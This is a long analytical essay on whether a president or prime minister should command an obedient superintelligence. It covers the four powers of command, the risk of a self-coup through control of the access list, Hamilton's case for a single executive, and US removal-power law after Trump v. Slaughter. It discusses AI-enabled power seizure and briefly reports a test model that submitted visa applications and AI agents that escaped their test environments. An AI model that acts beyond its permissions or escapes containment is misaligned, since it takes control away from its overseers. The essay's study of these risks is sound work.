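# Presidential or Prime-Ministerial Command of a Superintelligence and the Risk of a Self-Coup

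## What it means for a head of government to command a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system, or many copies of one, that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field, including strategy, persuasion and weapons design. If a state controlled one, someone would have to give it orders. The obvious candidate is the head of government, the president or prime minister who already directs the executive branch. Unlike a general or a company's chief executive, the head of government is known to voters, who can usually remove them at the next election. But a leader who commanded a superintelligence might no longer need the consent of the legislature, the courts or, eventually, the voters. Political scientists call an illegal seizure of power by a leader already in office a self-coup, and the fear of one is the main objection to putting a head of government in command.

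The phrase "many copies" is important to the definition. A single brilliant adviser still needs clerks, police officers and soldiers to carry out the advice, but a hundred thousand copies could also do much of the clerks' work and perhaps some of the soldiers'. Such a system remains hypothetical, as Giella notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), though some of the people building AI expect it soon.

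This section assumes that a superintelligence would be obedient, meaning that it reliably does what its authorised commander orders and has no aims of its own that compete with the order. The question of who should command it is worth asking only if it obeys. Much safety research aims to make it obey, but even complete success would not settle who should command it. The assumption is optimistic. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Present systems are far weaker and already do things that nobody asked for. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before the White House's new AI task force concerned a test model from the AI company Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

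### The four powers of command

Command is the authority to direct the machine, and it divides into four powers.

1. Setting goals: telling the machine what to achieve, for example to find every foreign submarine in the North Atlantic.
2. Approving actions: allowing or forbidding a particular step towards the goal.
3. Shutting down: stopping the machine, wholly or in part.
4. Deciding whose orders count: keeping the list of people whom the machine obeys, and fixing what each of them may order.

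The fourth power, control over the list of authorised people, matters most because whoever holds it can take the other three. Suppose the president sets goals, a panel of two ministers and a judge must approve any action against people on home soil, and an inspector appointed by the legislature can shut the machine down. But the president's own staff maintain the list, because this was seen as a clerical job.

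One Friday night, the president has the staff edit the list of who can approve the machine's actions and shut it down, replacing the panel and the inspector with the president. The panel's members keep their offices, salaries and legal powers. On Saturday, the president orders the machine to cut the legislature's communications. The machine checks whose approval it needs, finds only the president's name, and carries out the order. The inspector sends the shutdown command, but it has no effect because the machine is obeying the list, which no longer includes the inspector.

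A president might have the power to set a superintelligence's goals, approve its actions and shut it down, while the legislature controls the list of people authorized to command it. This president looks much stronger than one who controls only the list, but is weaker, because the legislature can remove a president who misbehaves from the list. The president is like a user with many permissions on an office computer network, and the legislature is like the administrator who grants them.

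The inspector could stop the machine by cutting its electricity if it ran in a single building and nobody had ordered it to protect that building. If copies run at a dozen sites, or if armed drones guard the gate and take their orders from the same list, using the physical switch also depends on the fourth power.

An entry on the list might name an office ("the president of the republic") or a person. If it names an office, then after a disputed election someone must tell the machine who holds that office, and whoever does so has great power until the dispute ends. If it names a person, that person can keep command after their elected term ends, and the machine comes close to what writers on AI-enabled coups call singular loyalty, which means obeying one person or a small group over the law and the institution the machine serves.

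### Presidents, prime ministers and heads of state

A head of state represents the country, signs its laws, receives its ambassadors, and opens its parliament. A head of government directs the executive branch. The president of the United States does both jobs. In Britain the king is head of state and the prime minister is head of government, while Germany has a largely ceremonial president and a chancellor who governs. The title "president" is therefore a poor guide to who would command a superintelligence. In France, the president and the prime minister both have real executive powers, so they might well dispute from the start which of them commanded a French superintelligence.

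The difference between a governing president and a prime minister that matters for command is how each can lose the job. Voters elect a president for a fixed term, which the legislature can ordinarily cut short only through impeachment or a similar process. In the United States, removal takes a majority of the House of Representatives and then two thirds of the Senate. A prime minister needs parliament's continuing support, and a bare majority can end the tenure in an afternoon without proof of any crime. This seems to make a prime minister the safer commander, but a prime minister normally leads the majority that would have to vote for dismissal. Parliament also cannot dismiss anyone once it has stopped meeting. Kārlis Ulmanis was prime minister of Latvia when he shut down its parliament in May 1934, and he went on to rule without one.

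### Self-coups, military coups and executive aggrandizement

Ulmanis carried out a self-coup, or *autogolpe* in Spanish. In a self-coup, the leader usually closes or disables the legislature or the courts, and may suspend the constitution or rule by decree. The best-known modern case is Peru in 1992, under President Alberto Fujimori. Leaders attempted an estimated 148 self-coups from 1946 to the start of 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies.

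In a military coup, unlike a self-coup, soldiers take power from the government, as the Chilean armed forces did from President Salvador Allende in 1973. This difference matters when designing safeguards for a superintelligence. Plotting officers start without command of the machine and must steal it, so passwords, guards and good computer security hinder them. A head of government who plans a self-coup is already the authorised user, so security against theft does not stop this person and may even help by keeping everyone else out.

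Executive aggrandizement is slower than a self-coup and harder to recognize while it is happening, because an elected leader removes checks one at a time through steps that each look legal. In Hungary after 2010, Viktor Orbán's party used its two-thirds parliamentary majority to adopt a new constitution and lower the retirement age of judges, which opened many judicial posts at once. Opponents of aggrandizement have no clear moment at which to resist, as they would if a leader broke the law on a particular day in a self-coup.

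A superintelligence could blur the boundary between lawful administration and a self-coup. If a statute had fixed the access list that the president edited on Friday night, the edit was illegal and the self-coup began there. If no statute mentioned the list, the edit was office administration, and the president broke the law only on Saturday, after the inspector's switch had stopped working. Leaders who attempted self-coups in the past needed cooperators, meaning the soldiers, officials, judges, broadcasters and others whose help or inaction makes the seizure possible. Many of these people waited for an unmistakable breach of the law before they took sides, and a quiet change to an access list would give them very little to react to.

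### The position in December 2026

No head of government commands a superintelligence today, or even the strongest existing AI models, which belong to private companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The company that trains a model decides what the model is for, which actions need a person's permission, when to withdraw the model, and whose instructions prevail when a customer's conflict with the company's own. Governments instead have influence, through contracts, requests and voluntary commitments. A ministry that buys access can set the model tasks within the terms of sale, as any large customer can. The US Commerce Department runs a voluntary review of new models, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the government has already used it on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company that declined the review would not break any legally enforceable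 commitment.

"Super Intelligence", a term now common in American news, is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, though readers could easily mistake it for a new technology. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing every federal department and agency to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Giella reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" towards objectives that people have set. Legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft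 a new one, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

The industry uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine, while the US government uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new one for models at or near actual superintelligence. On 4 December, Trump said of the new phrase, "Sometimes it might be too super," but defended it as more accurate.

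The White House also uses the label for its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Four officials lead it: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, as members. The task force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

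The Super Intelligence Force has little formal power. It has no budget and no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* on the day of the announcement. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The members also agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the meeting discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that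 Bloomberg reported and Stan relays.

The force holds none of the four powers of command, but its members bring the powers of their own offices. Ferguson's commission, for example, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The members disagree about regulation. Curi places Sacks and Michael among those wary of it, while Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have encouraged some oversight. Kupor nonetheless told Curi that there is "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. How far a president can enforce that unity depends on the removal power, which is the power to dismiss officials and so control how they act. The Supreme Court considered that power as it applies to Ferguson's commission in Trump v. Slaughter.

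The Justice Department has a separate task force with nearly the same name. It coordinates the department's enforcement work on AI and is its main link to the White House force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' compliance programmes, but said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026).

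The closest thing to a bargain between the government and the companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document from the same day as the renaming order. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed it, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that the signers accepted stronger internal controls and reviews of their models. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties and, as Stan noted, no timetable. Its terms do not give the president a say over what a model does or make him one of the people it obeys. For a president to command a superintelligence, the government would have to build its own system, buy one outright, or take one over by law.

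Presidential command also depends on some human keeping command at all. Giella reports that Wang, who warns that superintelligence is coming soon, has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI. That word could cover anything from an AI that drives a car, completing a task that a person set, to an AI that governs a society, setting the tasks itself and so holding at least the first of the four powers.

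Refusing to hand control to a superintelligence does not settle which people should stay in control. If they should be officials whom voters can remove, a legislature of several hundred members qualifies as much as a president does.

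## The case for one elected commander: speed and clear responsibility

Two reasons favour a president over an elected legislature as the commander of a superintelligence. One person can decide faster than several hundred, and voters know whom to blame when the decision is bad. Alexander Hamilton used both reasons to defend an executive branch with a single head in *The Federalist 70*, published in March 1788 during New York's debate over ratifying the US Constitution.

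### Hamilton's argument and its modern defenders

Hamilton thought good government needs "energy" in the executive, meaning the capacity to act vigorously against invasion, faction and disorder. In his view, energy depends first on unity, because one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any group, and these qualities diminish as the group grows. People often oppose a plan because they had no part in making it or dislike whoever did, and once they have objected they feel bound in honour to see it fail. Hamilton thought such quarrels useful in a legislature, where they slow a majority down and end when the bill becomes law. In an executive they never end, because the losers can obstruct the plan at every stage. If three officials jointly commanded a superintelligence in wartime, the one who lost the argument over its goals could reopen it whenever an action needed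 approval.

Hamilton's second argument was that a plural executive tends to "conceal faults, and destroy responsibility". New York's governor shared the power of appointment with a council, and Hamilton complained that when they made scandalously bad appointments to important offices, the governor blamed the council and the council blamed the governor's nominations. The public can rarely check the excuse "I was overruled by my council". A president cannot use that excuse if he or she has sole authority, meaning that no other official has a legal veto.

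Hamilton also argued that power is more dangerous in the hands of a small group than in those of one person. An artful leader could unite a council of six or a dozen in a common scheme, and the members together would have more influence than any one of them alone. He cited the Decemvirs, ten men who usurped power in ancient Rome, as more dangerous together than any one of them would have been. He thought people would suspect a lone executive more readily and watch him more closely. This argument applies with some force to a superintelligence, because five people who jointly commanded one might need to persuade only each other.

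The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule have made the best-known modern case for a strong presidency. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the US government's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 with its response to the financial crash of 2008. Both times, a frightening public event revealed a danger that few people understood. Experts disagreed about what to do, and the public demanded action. Legislators knew they understood little, so they gave the executive sweeping new powers and hoped for the best. Posner and Vermeule think this was rational and practically inevitable. They take from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, the idea that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. They argue that one should ask which institution can manage an emergency before asking which one ought to. Their argument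 would seem stronger if a superintelligence made events faster and harder for legislators to follow.

Posner and Vermeule do not expect this to end in dictatorship. In *Tyrannophobia* (2009), they call the American fear of dictators irrational, since the United States has never had a dictator or come close to having one, and they blame that fear for blocking useful reforms. They expect public opinion and elections to restrain a president whom the law restrains only weakly.

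### A company chief or an unelected project head

If the president does not command a superintelligence, somebody else will, and the most likely alternatives look less legitimate. An AI company's chief executive answers to a board and to shareholders, whose votes depend on how many shares they own. Most of the people the superintelligence would affect own no shares. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that AI needs to be "governed by legitimate democratic processes", a principle that counts against command by any chief executive, including him. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the companies' attempt to build machines that replace people.

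A government could instead appoint a project head, as the United States did when it put General Leslie Groves in charge of building the atomic bomb. But if the president can dismiss the project head at will, the president still commands the superintelligence indirectly, and the public may find it harder to tell who gave an order. If nobody can dismiss the project head, voters have no control over the most powerful official in the country.

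Defenders of presidential control make the same comparison with the civil service. *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses whether AI would let a president direct the whole bureaucracy. In it, Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, asks why that would be bad, given that the president is elected and the bureaucracy is not. Alan Rozenshtein, also a law professor, answers that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may reflect the will of the people better than any one of them does. He also suggests imagining the same power in the hands of a president from the other party.

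The comparison gives a president a stronger claim to command a superintelligence than a chief executive or a general has, but it does not establish that the president should command alone. Steven Cash (2026) disputes sole command in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, where he asks why Donald Trump seems to think that one person, Trump, should govern AI. The stronger claim also does not make a president less dangerous. The state could try to arrest a chief executive who turned a superintelligence against it, and the executive would start with no lawful command of the police. A president would already command the police, the army and the intelligence services, and would have the superintelligence as well.

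### Speed, from milliseconds to months

How much a single commander helps depends on how quickly someone must decide. A useful test is the scenario Rozenshtein imagines in an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military AI probes the industrial control systems of the electrical grid on the US east coast. Thirty milliseconds later, an AI at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, detects the intrusion and puts the probability that it is reconnaissance for a future attack at 99.7%. In less than another second, the AI rates monitoring as insufficient, probing back as inadequate and blocking as only a temporary fix, and chooses to counterattack. It finds its authorisation in "pre-delegated protocols", rules that officials approved earlier, and releases malware.

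Three minutes after the probe, the American system has taken the other country's air defences offline, damaged its military communications and destabilised its power grids. An officer at Cyber Command learns of the operation at 3:51, after it is finished. The president learns of it at 7:30, over breakfast, and the leaders of Congress find out later that day, when CNN breaks the story. The scenario does not require a superintelligence. Rozenshtein thinks such systems are possible with current technology or will be within a few years.

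Rozenshtein tells this story to show how machine speed defeats oversight by Congress and the courts, but it is equally a problem for Hamilton's argument. The president had no part in the decision, and would have had none whether he held sole authority or needed the consent of ten colleagues. People made the real decision when they wrote the protocols, perhaps months earlier, when nothing forced them to hurry. A cabinet, a legislative committee and a panel of judges could all have worked on the text without slowing the machine.

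*In Case of Emergency*, by the New York University law professor Stephen Holmes (2009), argues that urgency is a reason to follow rules written in advance rather than trust one person's discretion. Hospitals already work this way. Holmes describes two nurses who rushed in to give his comatose daughter a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag while the other read it from the chart, and then they swapped and read both again. Every second mattered, but they still took the time for a two-person drill, because people under pressure make mistakes that a drill can catch.

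Transfusions are all much alike, while a clever enemy will try something new. Holmes partly anticipates this objection by separating urgent threats from novel ones, which he accuses supporters of executive discretion of conflating. Nuclear terrorism was a new kind of danger after 2001, but it was going to last for decades, so officials had time to consult and revise their plans. His answer works less well for an attack that is both new and over in seconds, which an enemy's superintelligence might produce. But a president could not respond to that attack in time either. That leaves the question of what the rules should require the machine to do when it meets something nobody foresaw, and it seems wise to prefer actions that give people time to respond.

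In Rozenshtein's scenario, the machine rejected blocking the intrusion because a block would not last. But it had detected preparation for a later attack, so even a temporary block might have lasted long enough to wake some people up. If the protocols had let the machine block any intrusion at once but required a human order before it disabled another country's air defences, the block would still have taken less than a second, and people would have had minutes or hours to decide whether to attack.

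Within that range, one person has an advantage when only minutes remain, for example when a missile is already in flight, because a group must find its members, explain the situation to each of them and settle any disagreement. The advantage depends on the group's voting rule. Suppose a sole commander, like any other official, has a 90% chance of answering a secure phone within five minutes. If three officials must all approve, the chance of reaching them all in time is about 73%. If any two of the three are enough, the chance of reaching at least two is about 97%. These figures hold only if each official's chance of answering is independent of the others', which would be false if the enemy had cut the phone lines, and they leave no time for argument. A single commander is clearly faster when everyone can be reached but the group would disagree.

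When a government has hours to respond, its speed depends more on delegation than on having one person at the top. Posner and Vermeule list the closing of American airspace among the executive's immediate responses on 11 September 2001. Ben Sliney, an operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration, did not wait for the president before ordering all aircraft to land.

Over days and weeks, even a legislature of 535 members can keep up with events better than the phrase "too late" suggests, as the dates in Posner and Vermeule show. Congress authorised military force on 18 September 2001, one week after the attacks, and passed the Patriot Act, which widened police powers of search and surveillance, on 26 October. In 2008 it approved up to $700 billion for buying troubled assets about two weeks after the Treasury asked. It also changed the administration's proposal, for example by restoring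 some of the court review that the Treasury had wanted to exclude. But when the House of Representatives rejected the first version of the 2008 bill, share prices fell even more sharply than they had at the start of the panic.

Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that Congress acted quickly only because it handed over so much. But legislators deferred largely because they did not understand the danger and the executive's experts seemed to. Direct access to a superintelligence's analysis would give a legislature less reason to defer, while depending on the president for that analysis would give it more.

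The case for a single commander is weakest for decisions that take months. Deciding whether to let the superintelligence design new weapons, run the tax system or police a city resembles legislating, and Hamilton himself wrote that in a legislature a prompt decision is "oftener an evil than a benefit". Holmes similarly argues that secrecy and speed may be worth their drawbacks when officials carry out a security policy, but probably not when they make one.

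The four powers of command therefore need speed to different degrees. Setting long-term goals can usually wait for a debate, but approving a particular action sometimes cannot. Shutting the machine down may be urgent, but several people can do that faster than one if each has the authority to act alone. The argument from speed is weakest for changing the access list, the most important of the four powers, because that is almost never urgent. The main exception is the death or incapacity of a commander, which a line of succession written in advance can deal with.

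A defender might answer that if a rival country's system were improving every week, a country could fall permanently behind while its legislature spent months debating. Rozenshtein expects American officials to make this argument about China, and warns that an arms race could become a permanent emergency. The worry is reasonable and may justify quick decisions about computing power, security or deployment, but it is hard to see how it could justify letting the president alone decide who is on the list.

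### Whether voters could hold the commander responsible

Hamilton thought a single executive needed two things to be safe, "a due dependence on the people" and "a due responsibility". Citizens must be able to discover misconduct and to remove or punish the person who committed it. If the executive commands a superintelligence, voters must be able to find out what the commander ordered and still be able to end the command in an election.

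Secrecy makes the first condition hard to meet. Hamilton praised a single executive for keeping secrets and for being easy to watch, but secrecy makes a president harder to watch. After Rozenshtein's counterattack, a president facing angry voters could blame the machine's estimate of 99.7%, the protocols or the official who drafted them, much as the governor could blame his council. Having one commander does not remove this excuse. A record of every order and protocol would help if the president could not alter it and someone outside the president's staff could read it.

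The second condition is already weaker in the United States than it was when Hamilton wrote. Presidents could then seek re-election without limit, so they had a lasting reason to care what voters thought. Since 1951 the Constitution has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice, so voters can punish a second-term president's party but not the president.

A self-coup destroys both conditions. A leader who closes the legislature and controls the broadcasters can hide what the superintelligence is doing, and one who cancels the next election need not care who finds out. Knowing whom to blame does little good by itself. When President Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, he announced it on television, so Peruvians knew who was responsible.

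Goldsmith presses the opposite view in the conversation with Rozenshtein, asking why we should speak of dictatorship if voters elect the president and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein replies that this argument depends heavily on the assumption about the law. Engineers do not yet know how to build an AI that reliably refuses unlawful orders, and Congress may lack the will, or perhaps the constitutional power, to require one.

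Vermeule (2011) relies less on law. In *The Constitution in 2020*, which summarises a book he wrote with Posner, he borrows a comparison from the historian Thomas Macaulay. The Roman emperors ruled through a great standing army. England's Tudor monarchs faced few legal limits, but they knew that the nation would rise against them and win if they pushed it too far. Vermeule thinks the modern president somewhat resembles both, since he commands vast forces and is "enslaved to the opinion polls", but unlike them must win elections. He also cites research by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his collaborators, who found that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 a head, in 1995 dollars, had slid into authoritarianism.

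That is serious evidence about the past, although Hungary was well above the threshold when Orbán began removing checks on his power. It applies poorly to a president with a superintelligence, because every government in Przeworski's data needed large numbers of people to keep it running, and a rich country's officials, soldiers and taxpayers could refuse. In Macaulay's account, the Tudors restrained themselves because the nation was stronger than they were. An obedient superintelligence that could do the work of soldiers and police would give a president a force much closer to the emperors' army, but without soldiers who could form their own opinion of the ruler.

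None of this makes shared command safe, and defenders of a single commander can reasonably object to comparing the worst president with a committee that works, because committees also fail. Their members can blame each other for a disaster until voters give up on working out who was responsible, and, as Hamilton warned, a handful of them can conspire. They can also be too slow in an emergency when people will die unless someone acts within minutes.

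These objections are strongest against a group that decides everything jointly and in private. They are weaker if one person gives the orders and a named official in another institution can refuse certain kinds of order, because the public can then learn who ordered and who refused. Hamilton conceded that dissension does less harm when a council must only agree to the executive's acts than when equals rule together, though he still thought the harm considerable. The harm would be greatest during an attack, when a mistaken refusal could let a city be destroyed. A defender of presidential command could therefore accept a legislature's control over the access list and still oppose giving anyone a veto over intercepting a missile.

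## The unitary executive: what United States law gives a president

Congress's power to remove the access list from a president's control, or to let another official refuse an order, depends on how much of the executive branch the president has authority over. Under the unitary executive theory, the US Constitution gives the president control of all of it. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices adopted much of the theory in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which allows a president to dismiss the heads of a regulatory agency for any reason or none. The case did not involve AI, so applying it to a superintelligence requires extrapolation.

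### The text and the theory

The theory rests on two passages in Article II of the Constitution. The Vesting Clause places "the executive Power" in "a President of the United States". The Take Care Clause requires that president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Supporters reason that the president holds all of the executive power but cannot carry out every law alone, so other officials must act on the president's behalf. They conclude that the president must control those officials in order to answer for them.

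In the weak form of the theory, a president must be able to supervise officials and dismiss them for a good reason, such as disobeying a lawful order, but Congress may protect them from dismissal over a mere disagreement. In the strong form, a president may dismiss anyone who exercises executive power, for any reason. Some supporters add that the president may personally make decisions that a statute assigns to somebody else. An official who keeps a superintelligence's access list could refuse to make an illegal change and keep the job under the weak form, but under the strong form the president could appoint a more willing replacement the same day.

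The power to dismiss officials became the main subject of dispute partly because the Constitution contains almost nothing about it. The president nominates senior officials and the Senate confirms them, but impeachment is the only removal procedure in the text. The power to dismiss officials also gives a president practical control over decisions that the law assigns to them. In 1833, Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's deposits out of the Second Bank of the United States. A statute gave that decision to the Treasury secretary, William Duane, who refused. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order.

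If the machine were obedient, a president would have to dismiss only the people who stood between the president and the machine, and there might be very few of them.

### The cases from 1926 to 2020

President Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for back pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, ruled against him, holding that a president must be able to remove people "for whom he can not continue to be responsible". The statute did not limit the reasons for a dismissal, and lawyers still disagree about whether the ruling applies to laws that do.

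The Court upheld one of those laws in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, his executor sued for back pay, and the justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the commission worked more like a legislature or a court than an executive department. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protections.

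*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) concerned a prosecutor, whose work is plainly executive. A statute provided for an independent counsel to investigate high officials. Only the attorney general could dismiss the counsel, and only for good cause. The Court upheld the statute by seven votes to one, with Justice Antonin Scalia dissenting. It asked whether the protection interfered too much with the president's own duties, rather than whether the counsel's work was executive.

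In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court largely sided with supporters of the unitary executive theory. It ruled five to four that Congress could not protect the bureau's single director from dismissal at will. The general rule became that the president could dismiss executive officers at will, with two exceptions. Congress could still protect members of expert commissions like the FTC and some inferior officers, who hold significant authority but work under a more senior official.

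### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the same agency and the same protection against removal.

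The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that the FTC writes binding rules, enforces them in its own hearings and sues companies in court. He called all of this executive power and held that Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing the people who exercise it.

Hamilton argued that a council hides who is to blame, and Roberts extended that argument to everyone who exercises the president's power. He quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence", in which the lowest officers depend on the president and the president depends on the community. Roberts wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that an agency outside the president's control is still subject to politics, because it becomes more dependent on Congress.

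The last link in Madison's chain is the election that makes the president answer to voters. The ruling strengthens the president's control over subordinates, which is good for accountability as long as elections work. A president planning a self-coup would want that same control without having to answer to voters.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about how much power the decision gave the president. Congress had let independent agencies make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents could not control them. Now a company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a new rule from another and a prosecution started by a third. Congress would struggle to take back the powers it granted by simple majority, because a president can veto the bill and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses.

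The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and the largest gap in its opinion concerns officials below the heads of agencies. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court had held that Congress may restrict the dismissal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint. Roberts neither cited nor overruled that case, but wrote that "subordinates" who exercise the president's power must be removable. In *Slaughter’s Silence* (2026), the law professor Nick Bednar says he thinks the best reading limits the ruling to principal officers, whose only superior is the president, but he expects the administration to exploit the broader word "subordinates". Gillian Metzger of Columbia University, in the ABA Journal, called some of the majority's language "exceptionally broad".

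Lower courts have begun to address the question. In the first civil service decision to engage with *Slaughter*, a federal district judge reaffirmed *Perkins* and rejected the government's claim that Congress could not protect Comans, a dismissed senior civil servant, according to Lawfare. In a federal appeals court case about immigration judges, the *Corrected Opening Brief* (2026) defends the judges' job protections against a ruling by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The supporting *Brief of Professor Nicholas R. Bednar and Professor Amy J. Wildermuth* (2026) argues that the board's test would end protection for thousands of employees.

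### Objections to the theory and the replies

Many scholars object that the history does not support such an absolute rule, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor drew on their work in her dissent in *Slaughter*. Britain's Parliament often restricted the king's power to remove officials, so it seems odd that Americans who had just rebelled against a king would give their president a stronger removal power than the king's. Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 77* that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replied that "displace" may have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton had described removal as part of the executive power.

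The two sides also disagree about what the first Congress decided in 1789, when it created a secretary of foreign affairs and debated for days who could remove him. Congress deleted words that gave the president this power and substituted a clause that assumed he already had it. Roberts takes this to show that the removal power, like the power to pardon, belongs to the president, so Congress cannot limit it. Sotomayor answers that the House was debating whether the Senate had to consent, and never decided whether Congress could limit the reasons for a dismissal. In 2006, Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor whose work Roberts also cites, reached much the same conclusion about that debate. The dissent seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

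Critics also argue that the Take Care Clause imposes a duty to execute the laws faithfully, so a president cannot use it as a reason to ignore a law that protects an official. Defenders reply that a president cannot perform that duty through people he or she distrusts. Roberts quoted President Ulysses Grant: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?"

The practical objection is that controlling officials is different from being able to get things done. Bednar argues that presidents achieve their aims mainly through capable agencies, and that protected employees give franker advice and report more wrongdoing. In a 2025 survey, 22.5% of federal employees felt confident that they could report a legal violation without retaliation. In 2024, 72% had believed they could do so without fear of reprisal. Because both surveys came before *Slaughter*, Bednar blames the fall in morale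 on the administration's earlier treatment of the civil service.

A superintelligence would change this objection. A president who dismisses experts today loses their skill, which is a good reason to keep them, but a president with an obedient superintelligence could dismiss them and lose much less. The experts' willingness to report wrongdoing would matter more, since Congress might have few other ways to learn what the president had ordered.

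Supporters of the theory can fairly answer that control of the executive branch does not put a president above the law. Roberts wrote that the president is "not all powerful" and cited cases that presidents had lost, including *Youngstown*, in which the Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills in 1952. A president who can legally dismiss the person who keeps the access list may still be breaking the law by ordering an illegal change to it. But the president can also dismiss the attorney general, who is responsible for enforcing that law.

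### Trump v. Cook and the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected one agency, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), from the president. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Roberts and four other justices let her stay in office while her lawsuit continued. They held that Trump should have given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond, and that courts may review whether a president's stated cause is good enough. They did not decide whether he could eventually dismiss her over the allegation.

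The majority also held that the governors' protection is constitutional. The founders feared that even the suspicion of political meddling would ruin the currency. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and put both largely beyond the president's control. Private shareholders chose 20 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. The Supreme Court concluded that the Federal Reserve follows in that tradition.

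Sotomayor joined this opinion, but in her *Slaughter* dissent she asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should benefit from the principle. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might judge other protections by looking for founding-era precedents.

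This would make it harder to give a superintelligence's controllers independence from the president. The currency is shielded because politicians are tempted to misuse it, and they would be at least as tempted to misuse a superintelligence. But the first Congress created nothing like a superintelligence. Unless the Court follows the reason behind the exception rather than its history, US law would probably give the people who set interest rates more protection from the president than it gives the people who control a superintelligence.

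### A superintelligence in a civilian agency

Suppose Congress creates a five-member commission to run a superintelligence that collects taxes and enforces business law. Its members serve seven-year terms, and the president may dismiss them only for misconduct. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss all five without showing misconduct. The Court decided the point only for the FTC, but Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties", which this commission would do. Whether the president could also dismiss the engineers who maintain the access list depends on whether *Perkins* remains good law.

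The commission would give the machine its orders, because the statute names the commission. The president could tell the members what to order and replace any who refused. It is unsettled whether the president could also give the machine an order directly. Roberts wrote that officers exercise "the President's power, not their own", which would help a president argue for that authority.

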